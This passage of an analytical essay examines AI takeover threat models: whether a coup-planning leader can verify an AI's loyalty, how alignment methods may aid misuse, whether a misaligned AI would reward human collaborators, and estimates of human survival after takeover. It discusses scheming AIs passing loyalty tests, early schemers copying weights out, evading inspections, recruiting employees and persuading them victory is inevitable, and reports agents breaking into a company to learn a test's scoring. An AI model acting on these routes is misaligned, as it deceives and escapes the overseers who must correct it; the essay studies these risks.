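Watching for longer may not help. If a disloyal AI had a separate 10% chance of giving itself away in each of ten tests, passing all ten would raise the general's confidence that the AI is loyal from 50% to 74%. But an AI that has decided to wait until it is secure will pass the tenth test for the same reason it passed the first. To be 95% sure, the general would need a test that a disloyal AI passes only about one time in twenty. The AI also mustn't be able to tell the test from a real coup, which is hard to rehearse convincingly.

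A real leader might have better evidence than this, perhaps from methods for examining what goes on inside the AI. But a coup requires secrecy, and an executive who replaces his staff with AIs to hide his plans also removes the people who might have warned him about the AIs. He then has to use AIs to inspect AIs. If he passes a secret loyalty down through several generations of AIs, it has to survive every step. With a 95% chance at each step, it would get through ten generations intact only about 60% of the time.

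Outside auditors checking an AI for a secret loyalty may have an easier task than a leader checking whether his AI has goals of its own. Kwon and colleagues point out that a secret loyalty serves a particular person, which gives defenders something to look for. An AI with strange goals of its own may not favour anybody, so the leader can't begin by asking who benefits.

Whether 53% is enough to justify a coup depends on what the general has to lose. Suppose ruling the country is worth 100 to him, losing everything to the AI is worth 0, and his present command is worth 60. Even a coup that is certain to bring down the government is then worth only 53 on average, which is less than he already has. But if he expects to be in prison next month, his present position might be worth only 10, and he might well go ahead. Weak evidence of the AI's loyalty therefore does little to protect everyone else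 from a desperate leader, though it should deter one who is comfortable.

### Does better alignment make a coup easier?

A leader who wanted more than a 53% chance would need better methods of giving an AI the goals he intends. Everyone else has reason to want these methods too, because they make an AI takeover less likely. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that this creates a trade-off, because successful alignment protects people from the AI but may put them under the control of whoever commands it. A dictator can't carry out a long plan with an AI that doesn't reliably pursue his goals, so a failure of alignment gives people some protection from him.

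Friederich, whose argument the paper examines, thought this was true by definition, because a completely aligned AI does what its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that it depends on whose goals the AI shares. An AI aligned to a general is a danger to everyone outside his circle, but one aligned to every being whose interests matter morally would leave nobody out. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned well enough that it wouldn't seize power itself, but not well enough to run a dictatorship for someone else. Or it might be obedient enough to help with one catastrophic crime and still be liable to take over later. So the trade-off has to be examined separately for each alignment method.

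The most widely used methods train a model on feedback. People, or another AI, compare its answers, and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Companies use this to make models helpful, honest and harmless, partly by training them to refuse dangerous requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that users keep finding ways around the refusals, and that a small amount of further training can remove them. More importantly for a coup, whoever controls the training can use the same technique to reward obedience to themselves, so the trade-off between making an AI controllable and preventing its misuse seems real for these methods.

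The risk also seems real for representation engineering, in which researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to something like honesty or power-seeking and then strengthen or weaken them. This could make an AI less inclined to seize power, but it could equally make the AI more willing to lie for its owner. Ordinary customers usually can't access a model's internals, but its designers can, and so can anyone who steals the model or can give the designers orders. The method would therefore mainly help those already best placed to stage a coup.

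Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, may be the clearest case. Safety researchers want it because they expect to make mistakes with an AI's goals and need to be able to fix them. But anyone who gets hold of the controls can also put a corrigible AI to new purposes. A ruler who relied on one would have to guard its controls from the next usurper, as earlier rulers had to watch their own palace guards. If he made the AI resist all redirection, he would be safer from rivals but couldn't fix it if he had got its goals wrong.

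Robustness might be an exception. A robust AI keeps behaving the same way in unfamiliar situations and when people try to manipulate it. Work on robustness makes an AI's existing goals more stable but doesn't give anyone a new way to choose them, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no equally direct path from it to misuse. It could still make misalignment more dangerous if the goals were bad to begin with. They are also hopeful about AI control, which covers methods for staying safe even if an AI is working against its developers, and about giving AIs goals with a natural end, which offer less reason to seek power.

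The trade-off therefore probably holds for the most influential methods but not for all of them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, and they don't think it is a reason to give up on alignment, which may still be worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. They also find that the trade-off matters less outside the laboratory. Slowing a race between companies, or requiring independent risk assessments, would probably reduce both dangers. Releasing a powerful model for anyone to download is harder to judge, because more people could misuse it but a few people would be less likely to have the best AI to themselves.

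A leader also can't assume that progress in alignment will help him. Forethought wants developers to train AIs to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. If they succeed, the AI will be well aligned but won't help him seize power. He would have to retrain it and rely on his own alignment work, which he might have to do in secret and without the developers' best people.

### Is a ruler who follows AI advice on everything still ruling?

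Even if the coup succeeds and the AI is loyal, the ruler then relies on AIs to learn about the country, decide what to do and carry it out. A commenter on Davidson's note on human and AI takeover observed that the two are "not absolutely distinct", because a human who took over the world would do nearly everything through AI.

A ruler can follow an AI's advice without giving up power, just as a patient who follows a surgeon's advice still decides whether to have the operation. If control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, the ruler has it as long as he chooses the goals and can reject proposals and have his rejections obeyed. He might ask for cheaper electricity, accept the AI's plan for the power grid without understanding it, and still be in control in the sense that matters to him.

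But he also depends on the AI to tell him which goals are attainable and whether he has achieved them. If it supplies both the options and the evidence for each, it can lead him to almost any decision by choosing what to show him. Refusing an occasional proposal would be a weak test of his authority, because an AI that gives way on the design of a stadium might still resist being replaced. A king with dishonest ministers has the same difficulty, but he can usually play one minister off against another or consult someone outside the palace. The AI-backed ruler can do this only if he has kept some independent people or AIs, and each of them could also oppose him.

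His goals might also change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, where an AI shares a person's goals as they are now, from dynamic alignment, where it keeps following them as they change. Suppose a ruler takes power at 45 to make his country feared, but at 70 he would rather retire and hold elections. An AI with static alignment might keep making the country feared and treat him as an obstacle. An AI with dynamic alignment would let him retire. But it would also be advising him, so it could influence the instructions he gives it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind of alignment today's methods produce.

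One person could stay in charge if the AI were loyal and followed his wishes as they changed, if he could check enough of its advice to notice being steered, and if nobody else gained control of it. Forethought suggests that such a ruler might even remain in power indefinitely. Each condition could be met, but a leader planning a coup would have trouble confirming any of them beforehand, and he might have replaced everyone who could help him by the time he found out that one had failed.

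### Would other people be worse off under a human ruler than under an AI?

People with no part in the coup might care more about what they would be left with than about who rules. Davidson argues that they might fare better under an AI. Evolution rewarded humans for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still does. Developers, by contrast, put much effort into rewarding AIs for kindness, and they can watch an AI in training far more closely than society can watch a person. If this works, an AI will on average come closer to human moral standards than a human does.

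Davidson expects the kind of person who would seize power to be self-obsessed and likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others). An AI with alien goals might use up everything people need, but it would be less likely than such a person to want them to suffer out of sadism or revenge.

Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence. Future rulers might face threats and binding commitments where a single mistake could be disastrous, and an AI clever enough to take over would probably avoid stupid mistakes. He concedes that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well. This weakens the point considerably, because a human who seized power through AI would presumably have very good advice, although pride might keep them from following it.

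Davidson gives several reasons against his own view. The most interesting is that selection affects AIs as well as humans. Suppose, for illustration, that we score ten humans and ten AIs from 0 to 10 for the quality of their values, and that only those who score below 4 would seize power. Eight of the humans score 6 and two score 3, while eight of the AIs score 9 and two score 0. The AIs are better on average, by 7.2 to 5.4, but the AIs that would seize power are worse than the humans who would. This could easily happen, because people know much less about what future AIs will value than about what humans value.

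Davidson's partial answer is that whether an AI seizes power may depend less on how good its aims are than on whether it accepts correction and respects rules. Training could fail to make an AI obedient and still succeed in making it care about people. A takeover would then be strong evidence of disobedience but only moderate evidence of bad values. He also doubts that an AI's values would be very alien, because he thinks humans and AIs learn similar concepts.

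He also isn't certain that a human dictator would stay cruel. People with dark-triad traits often mistreat others to get something, and someone who already ruled an enormously wealthy world would have less to gain. This is some comfort, but not if the ruler enjoys cruelty or wants revenge.

A more serious difficulty is that developers increasingly train AIs on long tasks that a computer scores automatically, such as writing software. Davidson expects this to produce drives like making steady progress and using resources well, and an AI acting mainly on such drives might do little that humans would value. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, mainly to find out how a test was scored. They seem closer to this kind of AI than to the patient, considerate chatbots Davidson had in mind in early 2025. The break-in doesn't show how an AI would treat people it ruled, but it makes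 that harder to predict from a chatbot's good manners.

Commenters on Davidson's note questioned the evidence from training because a sufficiently capable model, like the general's AI, would behave well whatever its goals were. In the January 2025 version, Davidson wrote that developers reward AIs only for "being" nice and helpful. His May update says "appearing" instead, which concedes part of the objection.

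One commenter collected experiments in which language models played simple games that test cooperation. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 65% of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for humans. In another, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate over several generations, while GPT-4o agents ended up refusing to help one another. These results are a poor guide to how an AI would act if it could gain control of the world, because the models are old and, as the commenter noted, had no use for any winnings.

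Another commenter, evhub, thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Harder alignment makes a takeover more likely and makes the values of the AI that takes over worse. The question seems to depend mainly on how hard alignment is. If developers nearly always succeed in giving AIs decent values, an AI that seizes power will probably have some of them, and it may well be kinder than a human who wanted to rule the world. But Davidson starts from the assumption that AIs have good values on average, which is false if developers mostly fail.

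Others objected that an AI is much more likely than a human ruler to leave nobody alive. Hardly any humans want everyone dead, and most of what people want beyond physical comfort, such as love, admiration or even fear, has to come from other people. The reply was that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them. A ruler who could replace anyone with an AI wouldn't need them, and might find AIs better company. Nobody can settle this from history, since no human has ever had such power.

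Commenters also disagreed about whether people could recover from each kind of rule. A human ruler can die or change his mind, and his heirs may be kinder, whereas nothing can undo extinction. But a ruler with a superintelligence could ask it how to live much longer and prevent revolts. Human rule still seems somewhat more likely to end, mainly because it is more likely to leave people alive who could end it. Even so, one commenter preferred extinction to life under a ruler willing to inflict severe suffering.

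The comparison also depends on which human is likely to get the AI. A commenter pointed out that if laboratories guard their models badly, that person could be someone able and willing to break into a large company or a government, who would probably be worse than most people. With good security, that person would more likely come from inside a laboratory or a government, which might be a less alarming group.

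## Would an AI reward the people who helped it take power?

Somebody in a laboratory or a government might conclude that an AI will win whatever they do, and help it in the hope of a reward. This person would be a collaborator, meaning a human who knowingly or unknowingly helps a misaligned AI gain power. A leader who seizes power through an AI expects to give the orders afterwards, whereas a collaborator can at most hope that the AI will treat its helpers well. Even after taking all the power, AIs can still give some people money, comfort or protection.

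### What could a weak AI offer its helpers?

An AI needs collaborators mainly while it is weak. It may write excellent software but be unable to sign a lease, open a locked door or plug in a server. An employee could copy its weights to a computer outside the company, approve its code without reading it, or warn it about an inspection. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers what an AI with hidden goals might do if it were too weak to take over. Such an AI could influence employees, work with spies or secretly run extra copies of itself inside the company, all of which might help a stronger AI later.

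Some collaborators wouldn't want a reward. They might not know whom they were working for, they might share the AI's goals, or they might have grown attached to a chatbot that had kept them company for years. The AI's promises matter to the others, who expect to end up better off by helping it.

An AI could reward its collaborators immediately with money it had earned online, stolen secrets or useful medical advice. They wouldn't have to trust it to deliver a reward later, but what they received may not be worth much after a takeover. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes the same problem in reverse. If humans paid an AI today, it would have reason to doubt the money's value, because it has no legal right to property and humans could take the money back. After a takeover, the human collaborators would be in that position. Ten million pounds in the bank would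 buy only what the AIs running the bank allowed, so any lasting reward would depend on the AI keeping its promise.

### Why might it break its promise?

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, argue that a superintelligence would have no reason to keep its side of a deal with humans. They mainly discuss a deal with humanity as a whole, in which people let an AI grow into a superintelligence and in return it uses a significant fraction of the universe's resources to create a future people would like. But most of the argument applies equally to a private deal with a few helpers.

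Yudkowsky and Soares first consider whether an AI would keep its word out of honour. They argue that a good reputation is useful to people who will deal with one another again, but its benefits come late, and natural selection had trouble producing humans who kept their word only when their reputation was at stake. A general dislike of cheating was easier to produce, which is why people sometimes keep a promise to someone who can do nothing more for them. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would give an AI the same general dislike of cheating. An AI could understand when honesty benefits it and be honest only then.

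Training an AI directly to keep promises might not be enough either. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any resulting preference to be only loosely connected to keeping promises, and compare it to the human taste for ice cream. Evolution gave humans an appetite that once helped them survive and reproduce, but they now satisfy it in ways that do neither. Similarly, an AI might end up with an odd preference about promises that it could satisfy without rewarding the people who helped it.

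The AI that makes the promise may also differ greatly from the one that has to keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if companies have trained them to talk like honourable people. But they expect this behaviour to break down as the AI becomes superintelligent. They cautiously compare the superintelligent AI to an adult who doesn't feel bound by a promise made at age four.

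This part of the argument is a prediction about training, and it could be wrong. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of which treats promises as binding, and some of that might survive. Experiments with current models can't settle the question, but they do show that a model's cooperative words don't always match its actions. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), models played a repeated game in which they could apologise and pay compensation. GPT-5.5 paid in 29 of 30 cases after rounds in which it had exploited a cooperative partner, while Gemini paid in eight of 30. Another model chose to pay compensation and then transferred nothing. None of these models had power over its partner, so the results are weak evidence about whether a ruler would keep its promises, but they are a reason to judge a model by what it pays.

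Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an AI that sincerely wants a deal. Suppose its laboratory knows that a reckless competitor is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and this AI. The humans and the AI would both gain from an agreement, and the AI might be able to commit itself to keeping it. But the humans can't tell this case from one where the AI is lying or is mistaken about what it will want later. The AI could offer them a tool for inspecting its mind, but they would have to know whether the tool worked.

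### The last round of the game

Game theorists study promises of this kind with the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners in separate cells each face two years in prison. Each can inform on the other, which takes a year off the informer's sentence and adds two years to the other's.

| | B stays silent | B informs |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A serves 2 years, B serves 2 | A serves 4 years, B serves 1 |
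| **A informs** | A serves 1 year, B serves 4 | A serves 3 years, B serves 3 |

Prisoner A serves a year less by informing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both therefore inform, they serve three years each, although they could have served two by both staying silent. Staying silent is called cooperating, and informing is called defecting. The prisoners needn't be selfish, since the years can stand for anything they care about.

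A human collaborator is in a worse position than either prisoner in the prisoner's dilemma because the collaborator has to act first. By the time the AI decides whether to reward them, it has already received their help.

Players who meet repeatedly can do better, because each can punish the other for cheating. A simple strategy called Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, does well against many opponents. Suppose instead that players respond to one betrayal by defecting forever. The betrayer then serves one year instead of two in the current round, but serves an extra year in every later round, when both players serve three years instead of two. Betrayal is worthwhile only if the betrayer expects fewer than one further round on average. If the chance of another round is always the same, that chance must be below 50%.

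When both players know which round is the last, neither can be punished later for defecting in it, so they have the same reason to defect as in a single game. In theory, this can end cooperation in the earlier rounds too. If both will defect in the tenth and last round whatever happens, cooperating in the ninth earns no reward in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. People seldom know exactly when their dealings with someone will end, which helps keep them cooperative.

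A successful takeover would be a fairly clear last round in the AI's dealings with its helpers. Until then, an AI that cheats a helper risks being reported to the police, but afterwards the helper would have nobody to report it to.

### Could a collaborator read the AI's mind?

Two players can cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma if each can see how the other will decide. In work published in 2014, MIRI researchers wrote programs that played the game after reading each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate.

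Two FairBots will cooperate with each other rather than wait for each other forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It says that if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". A proof of it would cause each FairBot to cooperate, which would make it true, so by the theorem the proof exists. Both programs can find it and cooperate, even if their programmers used different languages.

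A human collaborator can't take part in this kind of cooperation. They would have to understand the AI well enough to know what it will do once it is a superintelligence, which is much harder than finding out what it intends now. The AI might be able to read the human, but that doesn't help, because it may learn only that the human will help whether or not it plans to reward them. The MIRI researchers designed another program, PrudentBot, which cooperates with programs like FairBot but exploits some that would cooperate anyway. An AI would see a trusting collaborator as similar to the programs PrudentBot exploits.

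Yudkowsky and Soares compare helping an AI in the hope of a reward to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. If the buyer can't tell them apart, buying makes sense only if more than 80% of the cars on offer work. But a clever salesman who sees that the buyer can't tell will bring out a broken car, even if most of the cars in the yard work.

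The programs are toy models, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect real AIs to rely on formal proofs. Partial evidence about an AI's intentions might be enough for a small deal. But if a collaborator could use a method to confirm that the AI would keep its promises, the laboratory might be able to use the same method to discover that the AI was planning a takeover. The collaborator therefore needs a method that the laboratory lacks or hasn't used.

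### When would paying be worthwhile for the AI?

Let *K* be the value the AI places on keeping its word, *R* the value of the reputation it would gain or preserve, and *C* the cost of the reward. The AI pays if

*K* + *R* > *C*.

Much of *R* disappears when humans can no longer punish the AI or refuse to work with it, and the rest depends on what else still exists.

| Reason to pay | Before the takeover | After the takeover |
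|---|---|---|
| Humans could expose or stop the AI | Strong | Gone |
| The AI needs more human help | Strong | Lasts until machines can do the work |
| Other powerful AIs are watching | Depends on how many there are | May last |
| The AI cares about keeping its word | Possible | Lasts only if its goals haven't changed |

An AI might have a reason to reward its human helpers if it took power alongside AIs with different goals and each had to rely on the others' promises. Cheating the helpers might make it look like a bad partner. The winners of revolutions often turn on one another, and AIs that had just lied to everyone else would have reason to fear the same from each other.

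This protection is weaker than it seems, because the other AIs might treat promises to humans differently from promises to AIs. They might also have better ways to establish trust. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two superintelligences could supervise the building of a third that both trusted, and gradually give it the power to carry out their agreement. If AIs can examine one another's code, they may not learn much more from how one of them treated a retired security guard.

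The cost of rewarding helpers matters at least as much as the AI's reasons to pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AIs control an economy that produces £100 trillion a year and owe 10,000 helpers £1 million a year each. The total is £10 billion a year, or 0.01% of output. If the AIs had instead promised humans half of everything, they would owe £50 trillion a year. Their reasons to keep that promise would have to be 5,000 times as strong, assuming they value each pound equally.

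An AI that values extra resources less as it gains more might find the small reward an even smaller sacrifice. But *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* points to a selection effect. AIs that would be satisfied with a modest amount have little reason to seize everything, so those that do take over are more likely to value every additional resource as much as the last. Giving up even 0.01% would be a real loss to such an AI, though still a small one.

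Yudkowsky and Soares mainly reject the large promise, and their case is fairly strong, because an AI would have to care about keeping its word as much as about half of everything it had. They also conclude that a superintelligence wouldn't give up resources to keep a promise "even in small quantities". That is harder to support because it requires *K* and *R* to be almost exactly zero, and the evidence that AIs won't have human-style honour doesn't show that they will have nothing like it. A preference for keeping promises that is too weak to stop a takeover might still be strong enough for an AI to pay its helpers a pension.

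The helpers might also pose a risk to the AI, beyond the expense of supporting them. They know how it gained power, and they have already shown that they will betray an employer for a better offer. If rival AIs or human forces remained, a cautious AI might count the risk of further betrayal as part of *C*. Once a helper was no longer useful, they could then be safer if the AI had never needed much from them.

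### What happened to people who helped conquerors?

Human conquerors had a sense of honour, and many broke their promises anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Europeans who made treaties with Native Americans, then drove them off the land once the Native Americans could no longer resist. The damage to their reputation wasn't enough to stop them. European governments already distrusted one another, and breaking promises to people they regarded as strangers apparently changed little. This is the main historical reason to doubt that other AIs would punish an AI for cheating humans.

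Their other example is Mir Jafar, who commanded the army of the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal. The East India Company, a British trading company with its own troops, offered to make him nawab in return for his help, and in 1757 he held back most of his forces at the battle of Plassey. The Company kept its promise but expected enormous payments from him, and in 1760, after he fell behind, it replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim. When Mir Qasim went to war with the Company in 1763, it restored Mir Jafar. He died in 1765, and later that year the Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes itself.

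So Mir Jafar did receive his reward, twice, but he held it only while the Company found him useful. He had very little control over what happened to Bengal, which the Company effectively ruled by the end. A collaborator should expect roughly the same from an AI that offers them an important position.

Some conquerors treated their allies better. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that rulers have often rewarded foreign supporters generously, and that Europeans mostly kept some of their agreements with Native Americans. The people of Tlaxcala, in central Mexico, fought alongside Hernán Cortés against the Aztecs, whose capital fell in 1521. The Spanish Crown later granted them privileges that most conquered towns didn't have, including considerable self-government. But Tlaxcalans were still subjects of the Crown, and they repeatedly sent delegations to Spain to defend these privileges.

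Spain continued to need Tlaxcala's people as soldiers and as settlers on the northern frontier. An AI with robots would have no such need, so Tlaxcala is a less encouraging example than it first appears. But the treaties with Native Americans concerned land that settlers badly wanted for themselves, and a collaborator who asks only for a comfortable house competes with the AI far less. The broken treaties are therefore better evidence that an AI would break a promise of territory than that it would break a promise of a pension. A few chosen cases also can't show how often conquerors reward their helpers. Estimating that would require counting the helpers who lived quietly on their rewards as well as those who became famous for losing them.

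### If it can reward helpers, why not trade with everyone?

If you lived under an alien species that oppressed humans and was building powerful AIs, you might side with the AIs, expecting a decent chance that they would give you something in return. The aliens might be worse than the AIs at keeping their promises, even if the ones you knew personally meant well.

If this reasoning is right, it also seems to apply on Earth without any rebellion. An AI that can make believable promises to a few conspirators could make them to everyone. It could sell its work and gain wealth and influence legally, while humans retired rich and slowly lost influence. Anyone who thinks AIs would reward their helpers therefore has to explain why the AIs would need a takeover.

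One reply is that an AI would keep its promises while courts could still punish it, whether it was content with moderate power or wanted everything. Anyone deciding whether to trade with an AI then couldn't tell from its behavior which kind it was, just as the general can't tell from his AI's obedience.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies incentives for AIs whose goals and abilities are unknown. In its framework, an AI can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks, so whoever sets the incentives can learn something from a task the AI completes. An AI's promise to reward a collaborator later gives no similar evidence, because a dishonest AI can make the same promise as an honest one.

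The reply weakens the case for trusting either deal, but the deals also differ. Paying 10,000 helpers is much cheaper than giving eight billion people a good share of the economy. Peaceful trade also leaves humans able to punish or correct the AI for a long time, and an AI might want to escape that as soon as it can. It could therefore be willing to reward its helpers but not to live by agreement with everyone else, just as gang members can be loyal to one another while robbing the public. But the collaborator would be relying on the loyalty of an AI that had just deceived almost everyone who trusted it.

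### How confident would a collaborator need to be?

*Let's compensate misaligned AIs* includes a formula for an AI choosing whether to cooperate with humans or help other AIs take over. The AI multiplies the reward from humans by the chance that humans win, then compares the result with its gain from a takeover multiplied by the chance that its choice decides the outcome. A human collaborator can make a similar calculation.

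Suppose an ordinary life is worth 100 to an engineer, and a takeover is worth 0 to her if the AI gives her nothing and 100 if it rewards her. If she helps and the takeover fails, she might go to prison, so that outcome is worth 70 on average. Her help raises the chance of a takeover by one percentage point.

If a potential helper thinks the AI has a 20% chance of taking power without her, staying loyal is worth 80 to her. Helping is worth at most 76, even if the AI is certain to keep its promise to reward her, because the takeover will probably fail and leave her facing prison. But if she thinks the AI has an 80% chance without her, staying loyal is worth only 20, and helping is worthwhile if she thinks the AI is more than about 8% likely to keep its promise.

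An AI looking for collaborators therefore has good reason to persuade people that its victory is inevitable, and may not need to convince them that it is especially honest. The calculation also assumes that a takeover would be disastrous for everyone the AI didn't reward. If the AI treated other people decently too, the engineer would gain much less by helping.

She also has to consider which AI would end up in charge. Redwood Research expects more capable successors to replace an early misaligned AI, and doubts that the early AI could easily give them its own goals. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the eventual winner is the AI she helped or one that honours its obligations, and a 15% chance that this winner would reward her. Her chance of a reward is then 7.5%, which is slightly too low to justify helping even if an AI victory seems likely.

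Someone who helped an AI take power might improve her chances of a reward by keeping something the AI needs, such as the only password to an important system. This would work for as long as the AI couldn't replace or extract it. But she would be relying on her bargaining power instead of the AI's gratitude, and a superintelligence would have a strong reason to stop depending on her.

### Could humans pay AIs to stay loyal?

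People could also try to prevent a takeover by offering AIs deals. *Dealmaking (AI)*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a research agenda in which humans promise to compensate AIs for being safe and useful, and notes that this usually assumes the AI has no decisive advantage. Redwood Research would focus on misaligned AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI might reveal its misalignment or stop sabotaging research in exchange for a donation to a foundation representing its interests, with most of the money held until humans could check that it had kept its side of the deal. Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, warns that rewards make little difference to an AI that is already too dominant. A weaker AI has reason to distrust an offer because its developer controls almost everything it sees.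 Potham (2026), in *Making Credible Deals With AI*, points out that a signed contract could be forged and an offer could be a test. *A taxonomy of barriers* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and check quickly.

Researchers have tested deals with AIs only on a small scale. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment published in early 2025, in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked instead of deceiving its trainers. It objected more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the promised $4,000 to causes it chose. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to pass its objections to Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models. Refusing unwelcome instructions is also very different from giving up a plan to seize power.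 By 2026 Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research and two collaborators at Forethought had proposed that laboratories mark genuine offers with a credible "honest" tag and compensate AIs they had deceived in tests. Transformer also notes that payment could backfire, since an AI offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its own past scheming might scheme to have something to sell.

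## Would people who hold no power be left alive?

Someone who helped an AI might be able to bargain with it, but most people would have nothing it wanted. Whether they survived a takeover would depend on what the AI did with the planet and whether it cared about them at all. Nobody has direct evidence on either point. Several people have published numerical guesses, and their reasoning shows fairly clearly where they disagree.

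### Why would an indifferent AI kill anyone?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that neither likes nor dislikes people. It would still seek energy, and plants and animals store a lot of it. Soares recalls, without rechecking the figure, that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day. The Sun holds far more, but the AI could take both. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched it.

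Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, is more concerned about a more familiar danger, that very fast industrial growth would ruin the climate. Greenblatt has a similar worry and suggests an AI's industry might even boil the oceans.

Soares gives another reason an AI might kill people. Humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks the AI would find it easier to get rid of people than to watch them forever. A commenter replied that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use very little of the AI's resources. That seems right if the AI already controls everything, but not if it has only just taken power.

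An AI could also be content with a small amount of energy. Yudkowsky doubts that this would protect people for long, because a company whose AI settled for a solar panel would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. A lazy AI might even build a hard-working successor to save itself effort. These are good reasons to expect that some AI would want to expand, and one may be enough to endanger people unless other AIs stopped it.

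Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around. Humans would be safe from an AI that felt the same way about them, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to build one.

### How much would it cost to spare people?

Greenblatt accepts that an all-powerful AI with no reason to keep humans alive would end up killing them. But in his Redwood Research notes he argues that the AI would give up very little by keeping them alive. The main effect would be delay, since the AI would have to move people into shelters or avoid wrecking the environment while it built its industry. He thinks this would probably take less than a month and very likely less than a year. Distant galaxies are slowly moving out of reach as the universe expands, so a delay would lose the AI some resources, but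 probably well under a billionth of what it could eventually get. Christiano guesses the loss would be between a billionth and a trillionth.

A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people would spend far more than this on many things, including protecting the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Yudkowsky replies to a cruder version of this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Some people who want faster AI development claim that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. The share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is

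*r*² / 4*d*²,

where *r* is the Earth's radius (about 6.4 million metres) and *d* is its distance from the Sun (about 150 billion metres). This comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't hand $77 to everyone who asks for it.

Yudkowsky later explained that he meant this point narrowly. Arnault can afford a $77 cookie, but he would buy it only if he wanted to. Yudkowsky also calculates that eight billion human bodies need only about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that falls on the Earth, so an AI that wanted people alive wouldn't need a large solar system. He and Greenblatt therefore disagree less than it seems. Needing so little energy to keep people alive doesn't give an AI a reason to spare them, but it does mean that a very weak reason might be enough.

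### How does Greenblatt reach 50%?

Greenblatt guesses there is about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motivation to keep humans alive. They might care a little about people, or they might expect to meet aliens who would reward them for sparing humans. They might also spare humans as part of an acausal trade, in which they act for the sake of agents they can never observe, expecting those agents to reason the same way and favour the AIs' wishes in return.

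An AI with only a slight motivation to spare people might still save no one. If it were impatient, it might regard a month's delay as a serious loss. It might also never get around to such a tiny priority, just as human organisations rarely get around to theirs. And if several AIs were racing one another, sparing people could mean giving up much more than a billionth of what was at stake. Suppose that pausing to build shelters would cut an AI's chance of beating its rival from 50% to 40%. Its expected loss would be a tenth of everything there was to win.

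Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would have a slight motivation to keep people alive at about 85%, and the chance that this motivation wouldn't be enough at about 20%. That gives a chance of 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%, that the motivation exists and is enough. He raises this estimate, partly because he sees perhaps a 30% chance that AIs would care a lot, which he defines as more than one part in a thousand. He also allows for AIs that don't want rapid growth. He ends up with about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people.

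| Cause of death | Chance or size of heavy losses | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a large fraction die | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people or drastically alter them | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people die on average | 5% |

Greenblatt's chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. That adds roughly another 25 percentage points, so overall he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them so much without their informed consent that they are effectively someone else.

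These are one researcher's guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. He later split the 85% into two parts in the Redwood Research discussion. He gave about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about people for their own reasons, and about a 75% chance that trade would give them enough incentive, provided they cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.65 × 0.25), or about 84%. But Greenblatt agrees that they are correlated, because both are more likely if powerful minds often care about weaker ones, so the combined chance should be lower. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity to about 35%.

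Greenblatt's relative optimism depends heavily on trade. If we ignore trade and keep his 20% chance of failure, the chance that a slight motivation exists and is enough falls to 0.35 × 0.8, or 28%. Survival would then depend on the AI liking people or not being interested in rapid growth. I put much less weight on trade than Greenblatt does, because the trading partners are aliens that nobody has found, or agents that nobody on Earth could ever observe, and they would have to want humans alive and well.

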